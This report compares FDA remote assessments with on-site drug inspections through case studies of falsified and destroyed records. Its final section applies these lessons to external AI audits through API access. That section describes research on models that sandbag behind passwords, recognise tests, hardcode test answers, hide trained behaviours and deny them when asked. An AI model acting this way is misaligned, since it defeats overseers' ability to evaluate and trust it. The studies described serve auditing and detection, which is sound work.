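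Remote assessments could have affected the Form 483 rate by changing which sites were left for investigators to visit. Most of the trial sites that the FDA assessed remotely were abroad, and foreign sites had slightly better results in the study, with 84.5 percent classified as "no action indicated" compared with 79.8 percent of domestic sites. Removing foreign sites from the inspection program should therefore have raised the rate slightly, but it fell.

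McGuire and colleagues suggest that trials may have improved. Electronic records and central monitoring could have helped hospitals and sponsors correct errors sooner, and new international guidelines and training came in around 2018. They call for more research on whether electronic systems were the reason for the improvement.

The FDA may also have become more lenient. In March 2020 it told sponsors that it would take unavoidable departures from trial protocols into account. Reviewers then lowered 12 percent of recommended voluntary-action classifications to no action in 2020, 10 percent in 2021 and 7 percent in 2022, compared with at most 2.5 percent in the other years. These changes affected only about 14 inspections and came after investigators had issued any Form 483. But investigators had the same guidance when they decided what to put on the form.

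Some of the decline may be unrelated to trials or the pandemic. The FDA reorganized its inspectorate in 2017 and created a specialized team for clinical research. GAO found that the annual rate of official-action classifications fell from between 3 and 7 percent before fiscal 2018 to 1 or 2 percent from fiscal 2018 through fiscal 2020. FDA officials could not give a specific reason for the drop.

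### Records requests and video at drug factories

Before the pandemic, the FDA had used records requests in place of visits at only about 10 drug factories, in countries with travel warnings. In fiscal 2020 it made more than 130 records requests to support applications and more than 310 in place of surveillance inspections, according to a summary of GAO's findings by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. GAO reported in November 2024 that the FDA carried out nearly 600 reviews in fiscal 2021 of records that investigators would normally read on a visit. The agency made only 365 factory inspections that year, 59 of them abroad. These reviews became less common as inspections resumed.

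The FDA kept using records requests for specific questions. It sent about 700 to makers of hand sanitizer and about 170 to makers of liquid medicines such as cough syrup, to check whether they were testing for toxic contaminants. It sent about 50 to prepare for inspections. It sent more than 500 others to factories that had never had a surveillance inspection, to find out whether they needed one. More than 200 did not, for instance because they weren't making drugs for the US market, and the FDA took them off its list. Records work well for this because an inspector who flew out would have learned the same thing at much greater expense.

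The FDA presentation *Remote Interactive Evaluations (RIEs) to Support FDA's Facility Oversight* (Tsinontides and Christensen, 2021) gives the clearest figures on decisions. By October 2021, reviewers who had requested factories' records had recommended approval in 256 cases and withholding it in 58, about 18 percent of the total.

The 256 approvals matter more for the detection rate, because they would include any factories whose faults did not appear in the records. The FDA could have estimated how many there were by inspecting a random sample of these factories soon afterwards and checking whether investigators objected to any, but it has published no such follow-up. The 18 percent is also hard to compare with the results of ordinary pre-approval inspections, because the FDA held some applications for a visit when a factory had a bad record.

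Tsinontides and Christensen also report that alternative tools reduced the need for pre-approval inspections by 56 percent, and that the FDA still met more than 90 percent of its deadlines. These figures show that the tools kept applications moving through review, but not whether the FDA approved factories it should have rejected.

The FDA carried out only nine remote interactive evaluations, which use live video, from fiscal 2021 through 2023. All nine covered foreign factories and were tied to an application or an emergency authorization. Nine cases would be too few to estimate a detection rate even if investigators had later visited every site. In its budget requests for fiscal 2023, 2024 and 2025, the FDA asked for the power to require these evaluations.

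The FDA has continued to substitute other regulators' inspections for some of its own routine surveillance inspections. It accepted about 100 European inspection reports for this purpose in fiscal 2019, more than 160 in fiscal 2020 and almost 200 in fiscal 2023. But officials told GAO that they do not plan to routinely replace surveillance inspections with records reviews unless travel stops again.

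### The assessment that GAO asked for

In January 2021, GAO warned that the FDA's alternative tools "are not a comprehensive or long-term substitute for inspections", according to the trade publication DCAT Value Chain Insights. GAO recommended that the FDA fully assess these tools and consider whether they could supply the information it needed, either alongside inspections or when inspections were impossible. The FDA agreed with the recommendation.

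In October 2021 the FDA set up a working group to review remote assessments across all its programs. The group produced the draft guidance for companies that the agency published in July 2022, and a set of internal procedures in October 2022. The FDA also finished assessing whether it could rely on inspections that European regulators, other than Switzerland's, carry out outside Europe.

GAO concluded in November 2024 that this only partly met its recommendation because the FDA had not finished two pieces of work. The agency planned to request records before some foreign surveillance inspections in fiscal 2025 but was still drafting the proposal, including the measures it would use to judge the results. It also still had to evaluate the international hybrid pilot, in which it had taken part in two inspections by May 2024.

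Even if the FDA finishes both remaining steps, it will not have measured how many faults remote assessments miss. The working group's documents set out when staff may use a remote assessment and how to conduct one. GAO's recommendation was broad enough to include a study of accuracy, but neither step requires one. The plan to request records first could provide useful data with little extra work if reviewers wrote down the faults they expected before investigators left for the factory.

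### British and European findings

Ou and McGuinness (2024) report in *Remote Evaluations* that Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, carried out 24 bioequivalence inspections from 2019 to early 2024. They count 4 critical, 29 major and 169 other findings for 2019 to 2023, but do not separate remote inspections from on-site ones.

The MHRA inspected these studies only from the office between October 2020 and June 2022, so it could easily sort its findings by date and compare that period with the time before and after. This comparison would avoid one problem in the FDA's data, because MHRA inspectors did not choose which sites to assess remotely during those months. But they may still have postponed some inspections. The result would also be rough, because there were only 24 inspections in all and critical findings are so rare that one or two would change it.

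The British part of the slides by Sellers and colleagues lists the subjects on which remote inspections of clinical trials produced findings, such as patients' consent, the reliability of trial results and the monitoring of data. So inspectors could find serious types of fault from the office, but the slides give no numbers.

GAO asked seven foreign regulators, including the EMA and the MHRA, how they had used remote tools. Six had used live video during the pandemic, and all six cut back once they could travel. GAO's account doesn't include counts of what they found. In the European Union, GMP certificates show which assessments were remote, so national authorities could compare later inspections of those factories with inspections of factories that officials had visited throughout the pandemic.

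### Announced and unannounced inspections

Remote assessments may miss some problems because sites have advance notice rather than because inspectors are far away. Regulators could measure the effect of notice separately by comparing announced and unannounced visits. The FDA's attempt in India in 2014 and 2015 produced no usable comparison, but a new pilot is better designed.

The FDA's pilot began in India in March 2022 and later expanded to China. It gives one group of factories at least eight weeks' notice and the other 72 hours or less, sometimes under an hour. The FDA records what investigators observe, surveys them, and tracks the time and money they spend. GAO judged that the plan had clear objectives and a thorough method, and closed its recommendation on the pilot's design.

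By May 2024 the FDA had started 114 pilot inspections in India (94 unannounced) and 28 in China (16 unannounced). It plans about 250 announced and 250 unannounced inspections in total. If investigators found serious faults at 15 percent of announced inspections and 25 percent of unannounced ones, a study of that size would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

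An internal evaluation of the first phase in India, finished in April 2023, dealt partly with practical problems. Investigators twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there. One factory had gone out of business, and staff at another said they were not ready for an inspection. GAO's summary does not compare the faults found in inspections with and without notice, and FDA officials expected the final results to take several years.

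The results may be hard to interpret because the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced inspection for safety, whereas most foreign inspections have traditionally had one. If announced visits have only one investigator, the unannounced teams may find more problems simply because they are larger. The agency would need to use teams of the same size, or adjust for the difference, before attributing the extra findings to surprise.

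Ordinary inspection results do not show whether advance notice affects what inspectors find, either. Routine GCP inspections are normally announced, and for-cause inspections normally are not. McGuire and colleagues found that only 9 of the 2,836 routine inspections ended in official action, and note that most official action by the FDA follows for-cause inspections. But for-cause inspections target suspected problems, so they would probably find more serious faults even with months of notice.

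### The halt as a natural experiment

The halt in inspections in March 2020 lets researchers study the effects of inspections. A factory due for a visit that February probably got one, while a similar factory due in April may have waited two years, for reasons unrelated to how well either was run. Researchers could compare their later recalls, complaints and inspection results. They could also compare factories in places where domestic inspections resumed at different times, because the timing depended on local infection trends, which presumably had little to do with the quality of local factories.

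Neither GAO nor the FDA reports such an analysis, which would mainly measure the effect of not visiting a factory. To measure the effect of remote review, researchers would also need to compare uninspected factories whose records the FDA requested with those whose records it did not, but the agency did not choose between them at random.

The FDA's published totals are only limited evidence of whether factory standards declined while investigators were away. The share of factory inspections that ended in official action rose from 13 percent in fiscal 2019 to 30 percent in fiscal 2021, but the number of these inspections fell from roughly 220 to 110. The FDA was making far fewer routine visits, and a larger share of the remaining inspections were for-cause.

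In fiscal 2023, when routine inspections were again the most common kind, the share returned to about its earlier level. This is mildly reassuring, because investigators should have found more serious faults when they came back if factories had deteriorated badly during the halt. But the evidence is weak, partly because the FDA had not finished classifying that year's inspections when GAO obtained the data. Also, by May 2024, about 63 percent of the FDA's investigators had joined within the previous five years, and less experienced investigators may overlook faults that their predecessors would have caught.

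## Cases: what records revealed and what visits revealed

Unlike the official totals, individual cases show how a particular fault came to light. But neither shows what share of faults each method detects. Regulators publish a case only when they have found something, so if a records review wrongly clears a factory, no warning letter follows. The number of cases from inspections and from records requests also depends on how often the FDA uses each. In fiscal 2025 the FDA sent 303 warning letters about drugs and biologics. Hartmann and Oestreich (2026) counted 135 that followed an inspection and 22 that followed a records request. Most of the others concerned websites, labeling or promotion.

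Cases can help test whether remote review is good at finding inconsistent records but bad at finding records that staff have falsified, hidden or destroyed. An inconsistent record conflicts with another record or with a rule, and a reviewer who has both can see the conflict from anywhere. A falsified record may be harder to detect remotely because people often alter or invent records to agree with the rest of the file.

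### Faults that showed up in the records

Both bioequivalence findings that Ou described were inconsistencies. FDA staff found the 36 misreported samples by comparing the original data with the company's submission, as an investigator in the laboratory would have done. But if someone had first changed the original data to match the submission, neither a remote nor an on-site comparison would have shown a discrepancy.

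Storing the reserve samples in the testing laboratory broke a rule, which FDA staff could have learned from the video tour or from storage records. They concluded from the laboratory's own paperwork that the study's data were still reliable, so their conclusion depended on the laboratory having kept that paperwork honestly.

Several warning letters based only on a records request cite companies that could not show they had done a required test. Manufacturers must test each lot of glycerin, an ingredient of many syrups and creams, for diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, which sometimes contaminate it and have caused fatal poisonings around the world. The FDA can check for this testing by requesting the results. *FDA Warning Letter to Indian Manufacturer* describes a maker of over-the-counter and homeopathic products that could not show it had done this test. Global Key Solutions' *FDA WARNING_LETTER*,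 a summary of a November 2024 letter, reports that Hangzhou Huiji Biotechnology lacked the same test and one for methanol in ethanol.

Records requests have also exposed broader failures. In October 2025 the FDA warned a Chinese manufacturer for lacking stability studies to support its expiration dates and not adequately testing its finished products (*FDA Warning Letter*). Guangzhou Four E's Scientific did not supervise the contractor that made its products, according to Global Key Solutions. Through another request, the FDA found violations at Tianjin Kilo, which makes the active ingredient of a chemotherapy drug (RAPS, *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues*).

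A company that had skipped the glycerin test could have made up a passing result before answering the FDA. These companies apparently did not, perhaps because they didn't know they needed the test. Records requests may therefore be better at catching ignorant or careless manufacturers than dishonest ones.

Some companies don't respond to requests for records. The FDA requested records from Aeroflex, a Brazilian manufacturer, in October 2025 and received no answer, according to the agency's warning letter *Aeroflex Industria de Aerosol Ltda* (May 2026). *Three FDA Warning Letters due to Unanswered Requests for Records* describes three similar cases. The FDA can punish a company for not responding, but an unanswered request gives it no information about the quality of the company's drugs.

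### A factory that the FDA checked both ways

Fancystage Unipessoal, a Portuguese maker of over-the-counter drugs, received one FDA warning letter after a records review and another after a visit. The FDA requested the records in March 2023 and sent the first letter that August (FDA's *Fancystage Unipessoal, LDA MARCS-CMS 657341* (2023)). Investigators visited in January 2024, and the FDA sent the second letter in June (FDA's *Fancystage Unipessoal, LDA MARCS-CMS 678453* (2024)).

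According to Global Key Solutions, the records showed that Fancystage had not adequately tested each shipment of high-risk ingredients to confirm what it contained. Ten months after the request, investigators found that the company was still relying on suppliers' certificates without checking them and had not shown that its manufacturing process reliably produces what it should, which is called validation (Global Key Solutions). Their Form 483 had seven items, including deficiencies in equipment cleaning (Global Key Solutions, *FDA 483*).

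The visit confirmed the remote finding and identified more faults. However, this was not a paired comparison, because the investigators could read the first letter before they travelled and the factory had ten months to change. Some of the additional faults also concerned documents. The FDA could have asked for validation reports in March 2023 and noticed there were none, so the visit may have found more partly because it covered more.

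### Global Pharma: eye drops and the wrong question

In December 2022, the FDA began investigating an outbreak of infections linked to contaminated eye drops made by Global Pharma Healthcare. More than 80 patients were infected; four died and at least 14 lost vision. The FDA had requested the factory's records a month before the investigation began, according to its warning letter to the company, *Global Pharma Healthcare Private Limited MARCS-CMS 657325* (2023).

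| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The factory makes the last batches of the drops that it ships to the United States |
| November 15, 2022 | The FDA requests records |
| December 2022 | The FDA joins the outbreak investigation |
| January 3, 2023 | The FDA places the company on an import alert because of what the records showed |
| February 2, 2023 | The company recalls the drops, three days after the FDA recommended it |
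| February 20 to March 2, 2023 | Investigators inspect the factory |
| October 20, 2023 | The FDA sends the warning letter |

The records showed poor controls against diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, a serious fault but one unrelated to the bacteria in the eye drops. The FDA may have requested the records as part of its wider check on makers of liquid medicines, since Global Pharma had listed a paracetamol syrup among its products for the US market. The request allowed the agency to act against the company's imports seven weeks before anyone visited, but patients already had the contaminated bottles when it acted.

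The FDA found that the drops were contaminated through laboratory tests of unopened bottles, which showed that 18 batches were not sterile. Bacteria from three batches closely matched more than 85 samples from patients.

The company's own test results were much more reassuring. An outside laboratory tested samples the factory had kept from its batches, and none failed. Samples taken around the factory in January 2023 contained none of the outbreak bacteria. Even if these results were genuine, they would have misled a reviewer who saw nothing else. The FDA pointed out that contamination is uneven, so a sample from a contaminated batch can pass. It also noted that the factory had taken its environmental samples months after making the last batch.

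The visit explained how the drops could have become contaminated. Many of the faults were missing work that the FDA could have discovered by asking for documents:

- The company had no study showing that its sterilization method worked.
- It had no records showing that staff sterilized the equipment that touched the drops.
- It sold the drops in multi-use bottles without a preservative and had never tested whether the formula could resist microbes.
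- It had run the filling machine outside its design limits for every batch shipped to the United States.

Investigators saw other faults in person. Staff had cleaned the filling machine, but a grease-like residue remained on surfaces that touched the product. Supposedly clean garments were stained and worn out. When workers demonstrated how they dressed for the sterile area, they did not put on sterile goggles, so the skin around their eyes was exposed. Video could easily have shown the missing goggles but might not have shown the residue.

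Staff first told investigators that certain bowls on the filling line were neither cleaned nor sterilized. They later retracted this but couldn't provide enough evidence that the bowls were clean. In a remote interview, with more time to answer and perhaps a manager off camera, they might have given only the second account.

A remote review focused on sterility would probably have found enough to justify stopping the drops, even without evidence about the grease or the garments. But the FDA would have had to send the request much earlier, before the last batches left the factory, to protect these patients.

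### Intas: records in the trash

Intas Pharmaceuticals makes drugs, including sterile injections, at a factory near Ahmedabad, India. Investigators arrived on November 22, 2022, and that day found torn production and laboratory records. Some were in scrap areas inside the factory, and others were in a truck about 150 meters away that was waiting for clearance to remove the trash, according to the Form 483 that the FDA (2022) issued on December 2.

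One laboratory employee admitted tearing up printouts when he heard that investigators were heading toward the room where he weighed samples. He put the pieces in a trash container and poured acid over them. Investigators later found the trash bag hidden under a staircase, and it gave off a strong chemical smell when they opened it. A manager told them that someone had spilled acid on the floor and wiped it up with tissues.

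Without a visit, the FDA had at least Intas's drug applications, including a pending one for an injection. A records request would have produced more, but Intas could not have sent a complete set. The instrument that measured water in drug samples could save its results electronically, but staff had not used that function, so the torn printouts were the original data.

Other scraps came from an unofficial log of alarms in the production areas. Staff had noted high humidity and low air pressure on November 20 and 21, but those comments did not appear in the official monitoring system. In that system, staff had classed all the alarms as non-critical and attributed most of them to "cleaning activity". A remote reviewer with full access to the system would have seen that explanation but had nothing to compare it with.

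The laboratory also reported false microbe counts. To check that a sterile area is clean, a laboratory collects samples on plates, lets any microbes grow and counts the colonies. Investigators recounted some plates soon after the laboratory's staff had read them and found more colonies than the staff had reported. For one sample from the cleanest area, the staff had reported "Nil", but the plate had growth on it. A second analyst had checked the counts and the paperwork was consistent, so investigators could show that the counts were wrong only while the laboratory still had the plates.

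Intas reported no result beyond its action limits in the cleanest areas from January 2020 until the inspection, according to the FDA's warning letter, *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited MARCS-CMS 652067* (2023). Counts this good might have made a remote reviewer suspicious, but a well-run factory could have the same record.

Intas's computers also held plenty of evidence. Laboratories measure impurities with chromatography, which draws a peak for each substance in a sample, and an analyst can make an impurity look smaller by changing where its peak begins and ends. Intas analysts had changed peaks this way without proper controls. When staff reprocessed some of the data consistently during the inspection, one result that had been within the limit fell outside it. The laboratory had also aborted hundreds of chromatography runs in less than three years, and the company had left a failed batch out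 of a validation report.

An expert with the original data files could have found most of this from an office, so a thorough remote review would probably have given Intas a bad result. RegDataLab's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited* lists the actual inspection under the most serious classification. But a remote review would probably have missed the destruction of records, which was the clearest sign that the FDA could not trust the rest of the file. Staff who knew a video tour was coming could have sent the truck away beforehand.

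The FDA found more manipulation at Intas after a visit in May 2023. It described an "egregious pattern of recording and altering defect counts" to keep batches within rejection limits, according to *FDA again warns drug facility where workers poured acid on quality data* (Becker's Hospital Review).

### Synapse: what earlier inspections missed

Data analysis has also exposed falsification that inspectors had missed. Synapse Labs, a contract research organization in Pune, India, ran bioequivalence studies for generic-drug companies. The FDA analyzed data submitted from several of these studies and found anomalies indicating that the data had been falsified (FDA, *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*, 2024). Synapse replied that several regulators, including the FDA, had inspected it without detecting the problem. The FDA restated this point in its final letter but did not accept it as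 an excuse.

The agency had raised concerns about five studies. In one, the first half of the volunteers varied as healthy people normally do, while almost everyone in the second half absorbed the generic and the original equally well. In another, Synapse dosed the volunteers in four groups. The first three absorbed 18, 36 and 22 percent more from the generic than from the original, and the fourth absorbed 17 percent less. The study passed, but it would have failed without the fourth group.

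Some pairs of volunteers also had almost identical drug levels over time. Synapse argued that one such pair differed by as much as 183 percent. The FDA answered that this figure came from two drug levels too low for the test to measure reliably. At 13 of the 15 reliable time points, the two volunteers' values were within 20 percent of each other.

The case is weaker evidence against visits than it first appears. Earlier inspectors may have examined other studies, and a Spanish inspection did find suspicious data. There were similar concerns about 18 studies. The FDA already knew about the European findings when it first wrote to Synapse in February 2024, so those findings may have prompted the FDA's analysis. Comparing the volunteers' results with one another probably mattered most, and inspectors can do that on site or in an office.

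The FDA rejected all of Synapse's studies, although as of June 2024 it had found no safety problems with the drugs that relied on them.

### Synchron: suspicious data and a notebook

At Synchron Research Services, another Indian contract research organization, the FDA used data analysis and a visit together. Its staff inspected the company in November 2019 and noticed that the results of one study changed around the halfway point. They asked Synchron to analyze the two groups of volunteers separately. The FDA gave these results for the ratio of the generic's peak level in the blood to the original's:

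| Volunteers | Ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | 1.36 | 1.16 to 1.59 | Fail |
| 42 to 72 | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.89 | Fail |
| All 72 | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.19 | Pass |

The whole interval normally has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25 to pass. The generic was too strong in one group and too weak in the other, and the differences nearly canceled out. The FDA also found 16 pairs of volunteers, one from each group, whose drug levels over time were nearly identical. It considered this a sign that someone had substituted samples.

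None of these calculations required a visit, but on site FDA staff found a loose notebook that listed 14 of the 16 pairs. Synchron said an employee had used it to track samples that needed retesting. That explanation did not fit the records, since samples from 66 volunteers needed retesting and the notebook listed only 28. Data analysis had shown that the results were implausible, and the notebook suggested that someone at the company knew which samples matched.

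The FDA agreed that Synchron's study records were complete. After the inspection, it analyzed more data from its own files and raised similar concerns about six other studies. Investigators had discussed the suspicious pairs with the company but had not listed them on Form 483, so a count of the items on those forms would not have included the most serious finding.

### Which false records can be caught from a distance

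These cases support the distinction between inconsistent and falsified records, with some exceptions.

| Condition of the record | Example | Remote review | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with another record | Ou's 36 samples | Finds it by comparing the two | Finds it the same way |
| Company never created it | Glycerin tests | Finds the gap if reviewers ask | Finds the gap if investigators ask |
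| Possibly genuine but misleading | Global Pharma's sterility tests | Needs independent samples | May reveal the poor conditions behind it |
| Falsified, with implausible patterns | Synapse, Synchron | Can find it with the full data | Can find it if inspectors analyze the data |
| Falsified, with plausible values | Intas's microbe counts | Likely to miss it | Can find it while the plates exist |
| Destroyed, with no other copy | Intas's torn printouts | Likely to miss it | Can find the pieces if investigators arrive in time |

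The main exception is that remote reviewers can catch some falsified data. Drug levels vary from person to person in ways that are hard to invent, and substituting one volunteer's samples for another's produces two sets of results that look alike. But a false count of zero colonies on a plate looks the same as a real one. Remote review should therefore be better at detecting fabrication in detailed data, such as repeated blood measurements, than in a short list of passing results.

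A record can also be suspicious when nothing in the file contradicts it. *Bioanalytical Issues from Recent FDA BIMO Inspections and Remote Regulatory Assessments* (Zhang, 2024) described a study of a drug containing a substance the body makes naturally. Several volunteers had more of it in their blood before taking the generic than before taking the original, although neither drug could have had any effect yet. FDA staff found no discrepancies in the laboratory's analysis but rejected the data because the company couldn't explain the difference.

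Reviewers can find such patterns only if they have the original data in a form they can analyze. In Zhang's session, McGuinness showed a case in which someone had removed the date and time of a measurement from a printout before review. A remote reviewer who receives only the printout may never learn when the laboratory took the measurement. The MHRA does not accept paper or PDF copies as the raw data when a laboratory recorded the measurements electronically.

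Manufacturers can give false documents to visiting investigators too. In 2019, staff at Ningbo Huize, a Chinese manufacturer, gave FDA investigators falsified cleaning reports and batch records during an inspection, according to BioPharm International's *Data Integrity Violations Draw Strong FDA Rebukes*. The forgeries were obvious, and the FDA banned the company's products from import. More careful forgeries might have fooled investigators who only read what staff gave them, whereas investigators at Intas recounted the plates and searched the trash.

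## What the drug experience suggests about overseeing AI through an API alone

Investigators found the torn printouts at Intas because they were in the building and could look through the trash. People who examine AI models from outside usually have much less freedom. Many can only send a model inputs and read its outputs through an application programming interface (API), the channel customers use to build the model into their own software. They cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how it responds), its training data or the company's internal records. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies often limit outside evaluators to queries and give them days rather than weeks to work.

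Testing an AI model through an API is in one respect more like testing purchased tablets in a laboratory than touring a factory by video, because the examiner handles the product but does not see how the company makes it. Drug regulators do not accept such laboratory tests in place of an inspection. Whether API testing could replace inspection of an AI company depends partly on how much more examiners can learn from testing a model than from testing a tablet.

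### What each kind of access allows

Through an API, an examiner can ask a model for help with something dangerous, reword the request hundreds of times and measure how often the model complies. Software can run thousands of these tests overnight. A cooperative company can make this access much more useful without revealing the model's internals. It can switch off the filters that screen customers' requests, show the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or supply a version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues class all of this as black-box access, because the examiner sees only what goes in and what comes out.

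With white-box access, an examiner can record a model's internal activity while it processes a sentence, alter that activity to see what changes, and retrain the model. Retraining can reveal an ability that the model does not show when asked. If its test score jumps after training on a handful of examples, it may have had the ability all along. Charnock and colleagues put some of these powers in a middle category, grey-box access. For example, a company can let an examiner retrain a model through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

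An examiner needs to read documents and talk to people to learn how carefully the company works, because neither the weights nor the outputs show this. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information a company could share: its training data, how it sets up the model for users, its own test results and methods, and its safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also want auditors to see how a company allocates computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff.

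| Part of a remote drug assessment | Nearest equivalent at an AI company | Part of API-only access? |
|---|---|---|
| Records request | Training data, internal test results, records of safety decisions | No |
| Interviews by video | Interviews with researchers and security staff | No |
| Video tour | Watching how staff train, guard and use the model | No |
| Original data files for the regulator to analyze | Weights and internal activity | No |
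| None (regulators test samples separately) | Sending the model inputs and reading its outputs | Yes |

API-only access therefore lacks nearly everything that makes up a remote drug assessment. But it lets the examiner test the product directly, as often as the company's limits allow, without relying on an employee to show it on camera. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system and are easy to repeat. It also says that query access avoids some of the risks of deeper access.

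A model is also better suited to product testing than a drug. The contamination in Global Pharma's eye drops was uneven, so one clean bottle was poor evidence that the next was clean. An AI company can serve the same weights to millions of people, and a fault an examiner finds in one session is present for everyone using the same version and settings.

The examiner still has a sampling problem, though, because the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 of the prompts an examiner might try. A test of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 10 percent chance of producing that answer at least once. The examiner would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance. If the behavior appears only after a particular password or phrase, random testing will almost never find it.

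### Who controls what the examiner sees

An examiner using an API picks every question, which is an improvement on a video tour, where staff decide where to point the camera. But the company still chooses the model, its settings, the filters around it and how many queries to accept. An examiner who gets only refusals may be unable to tell whether the model lacks an ability or a safeguard is blocking it. The examiner also has to think of the right question, as the Global Pharma case illustrates.

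A drug inspector who watches a factory by video can at least check that it is the right factory, but it is harder to know whether the version of a model under test is the one in use. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may change a model so much during a 20-day evaluation that it releases something quite different. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want those conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, with automated checks between audits. An API is good for such checks because an examiner can rerun the same questions every night, which is more often than any drug regulator could visit a factory.

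A dishonest company could connect the examiner's account to a better-behaved model than the one its customers get. This hypothetical deception would be equivalent to showing an inspector a false batch record. The examiner could check for it by opening an ordinary customer account under another name and comparing the answers, but this would not work for a model the company has not released. An examiner on the premises might be able to confirm that the weights under test are the ones running on the company's servers.

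A remote drug assessment cannot be a surprise. Testing through an API can be unannounced, as an on-site inspection can, because an examiner with an ordinary customer account can test a released model at any hour without telling anyone.

However, the model itself may behave differently when tested, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading models can already do this. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, could not rule out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low rates of deception partly because it recognized the tests.

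A surprise visit limits how much factory staff can prepare. Hiding the examiner's identity from an AI company does not have the same effect on a model, because the questions may still look like a test. The examiner would need more realistic questions, records of how the model behaved with real users, or a way to read its internal activity. API access alone allows only the first.

### What happens only inside the company

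A company may use its newest model internally before releasing it, or never release it. Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm even if no outsider uses it. They also argue that testing a model in isolation cannot establish whether the company protects its weights from theft or makes sensible decisions about safety. They want auditors to examine the company as a whole, for much the same reason that GMP covers a factory's systems as well as its tablets.

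As with ICMRA's scale of observational complexity, how much an examiner loses by staying outside the company depends on the question. An examiner can use an API to largely settle whether a released model will explain how to carry out a dangerous task. Finding out whether managers followed the company's safety policy before an internal launch requires records and probably interviews. Finding out whether an employee could walk out with the model's weights might require a visit.

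Remote records reviews may work better at AI companies than at drug factories. The paper records and poor video that hampered ICMRA's members matter less at AI developers, which do nearly all their work on computers. Many of their systems can log who did what and when, and an examiner with direct access to those logs could learn a great deal without visiting. An AI company could still delete a log or choose not to keep one, much as the laboratory at Intas left its instrument's electronic storage unused. But of the gaps between API-only access and a full inspection, the lack of documents is probably the easiest to close remotely.

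### Experiments with planted faults

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued for deeper access before most of the relevant experiments had been run. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite it as evidence that query-only methods had proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only in response to a hidden cue.

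Researchers have since tested such claims by training a model to have a hidden behavior, asking an examiner to find it, and counting the successes. Drug regulators could never run such a test. Because the researchers planted the behavior, they know the true detection rate.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to admit the behavior when asked. Some models flattered every user, some quietly favored one country's interests when discussing policy, and some gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

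| Tool the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate | Needs access to internal activity? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | No |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% | No |
| Varied conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% | No |
| Varied opening words for the model's own answers | 51.6% | No |
| Summaries from an automated testing program | 30.9% | No |
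| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% | Yes |

The three best tools did not need access to the model's internals. In each, a second AI model wrote a wide range of inputs, and the agent looked through the results. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on models with stronger training against disclosure. In the hardest group, no tool added more than about 2 points to what the agent achieved by chatting.

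The white-box tools often found something that the agent failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just produced the expected test answers. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognizable concepts pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The same tool helped the agent identify another model's skepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. But two query-only tools reached 15 of 16 on that model.

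Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with simpler secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Their models contained a secret word, followed a coded instruction or had learned the user's gender, and denied this when asked. The most effective method was to write the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish it. With this and a related method, an AI examiner uncovered the secret more than 90 percent of the time in two of the three settings. Reading the models' internal activity also helped, but less. Almost no method worked when the researchers asked directly for the secret word.

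These two studies are good evidence that a skilled examiner can find a lot through queries, and that access to a model's internals does not guarantee better results. They are less encouraging for an examiner with an ordinary customer account, because some of the best methods require the examiner to write part of the model's reply or have the model write the user's messages, and a standard API may not allow either. Cywiński and colleagues also told their examiner what kind of secret to look for, which a regulator would not know.

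Retraining a model appears to be more useful than reading its internal activity. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest on detecting sandbagging, which is when a model scores below its real ability on a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the examiners.

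The examining team first had 160 working hours to question the models, read transcripts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three harmless ones. It then had another 80 hours and could also retrain the models. It identified the sandbagger it had missed but still misjudged three of the five.

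A detection rate alone would hide this kind of failure, since an examiner who accuses every model will catch every sandbagger. Retraining on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless ones too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend retraining mainly to remove sandbagging, which may be enough for an examiner who wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

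The contest does not isolate the value of white-box access, because the team had probes as well as queries from the start. In the second phase, the same people also had more time with the same models. Five models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers further support for retraining. Light retraining on a small, fixed set of examples exposed hidden behaviors without the cue that triggered them. This could save an examiner a long search through possible prompts, but nobody has yet compared the method properly with others.

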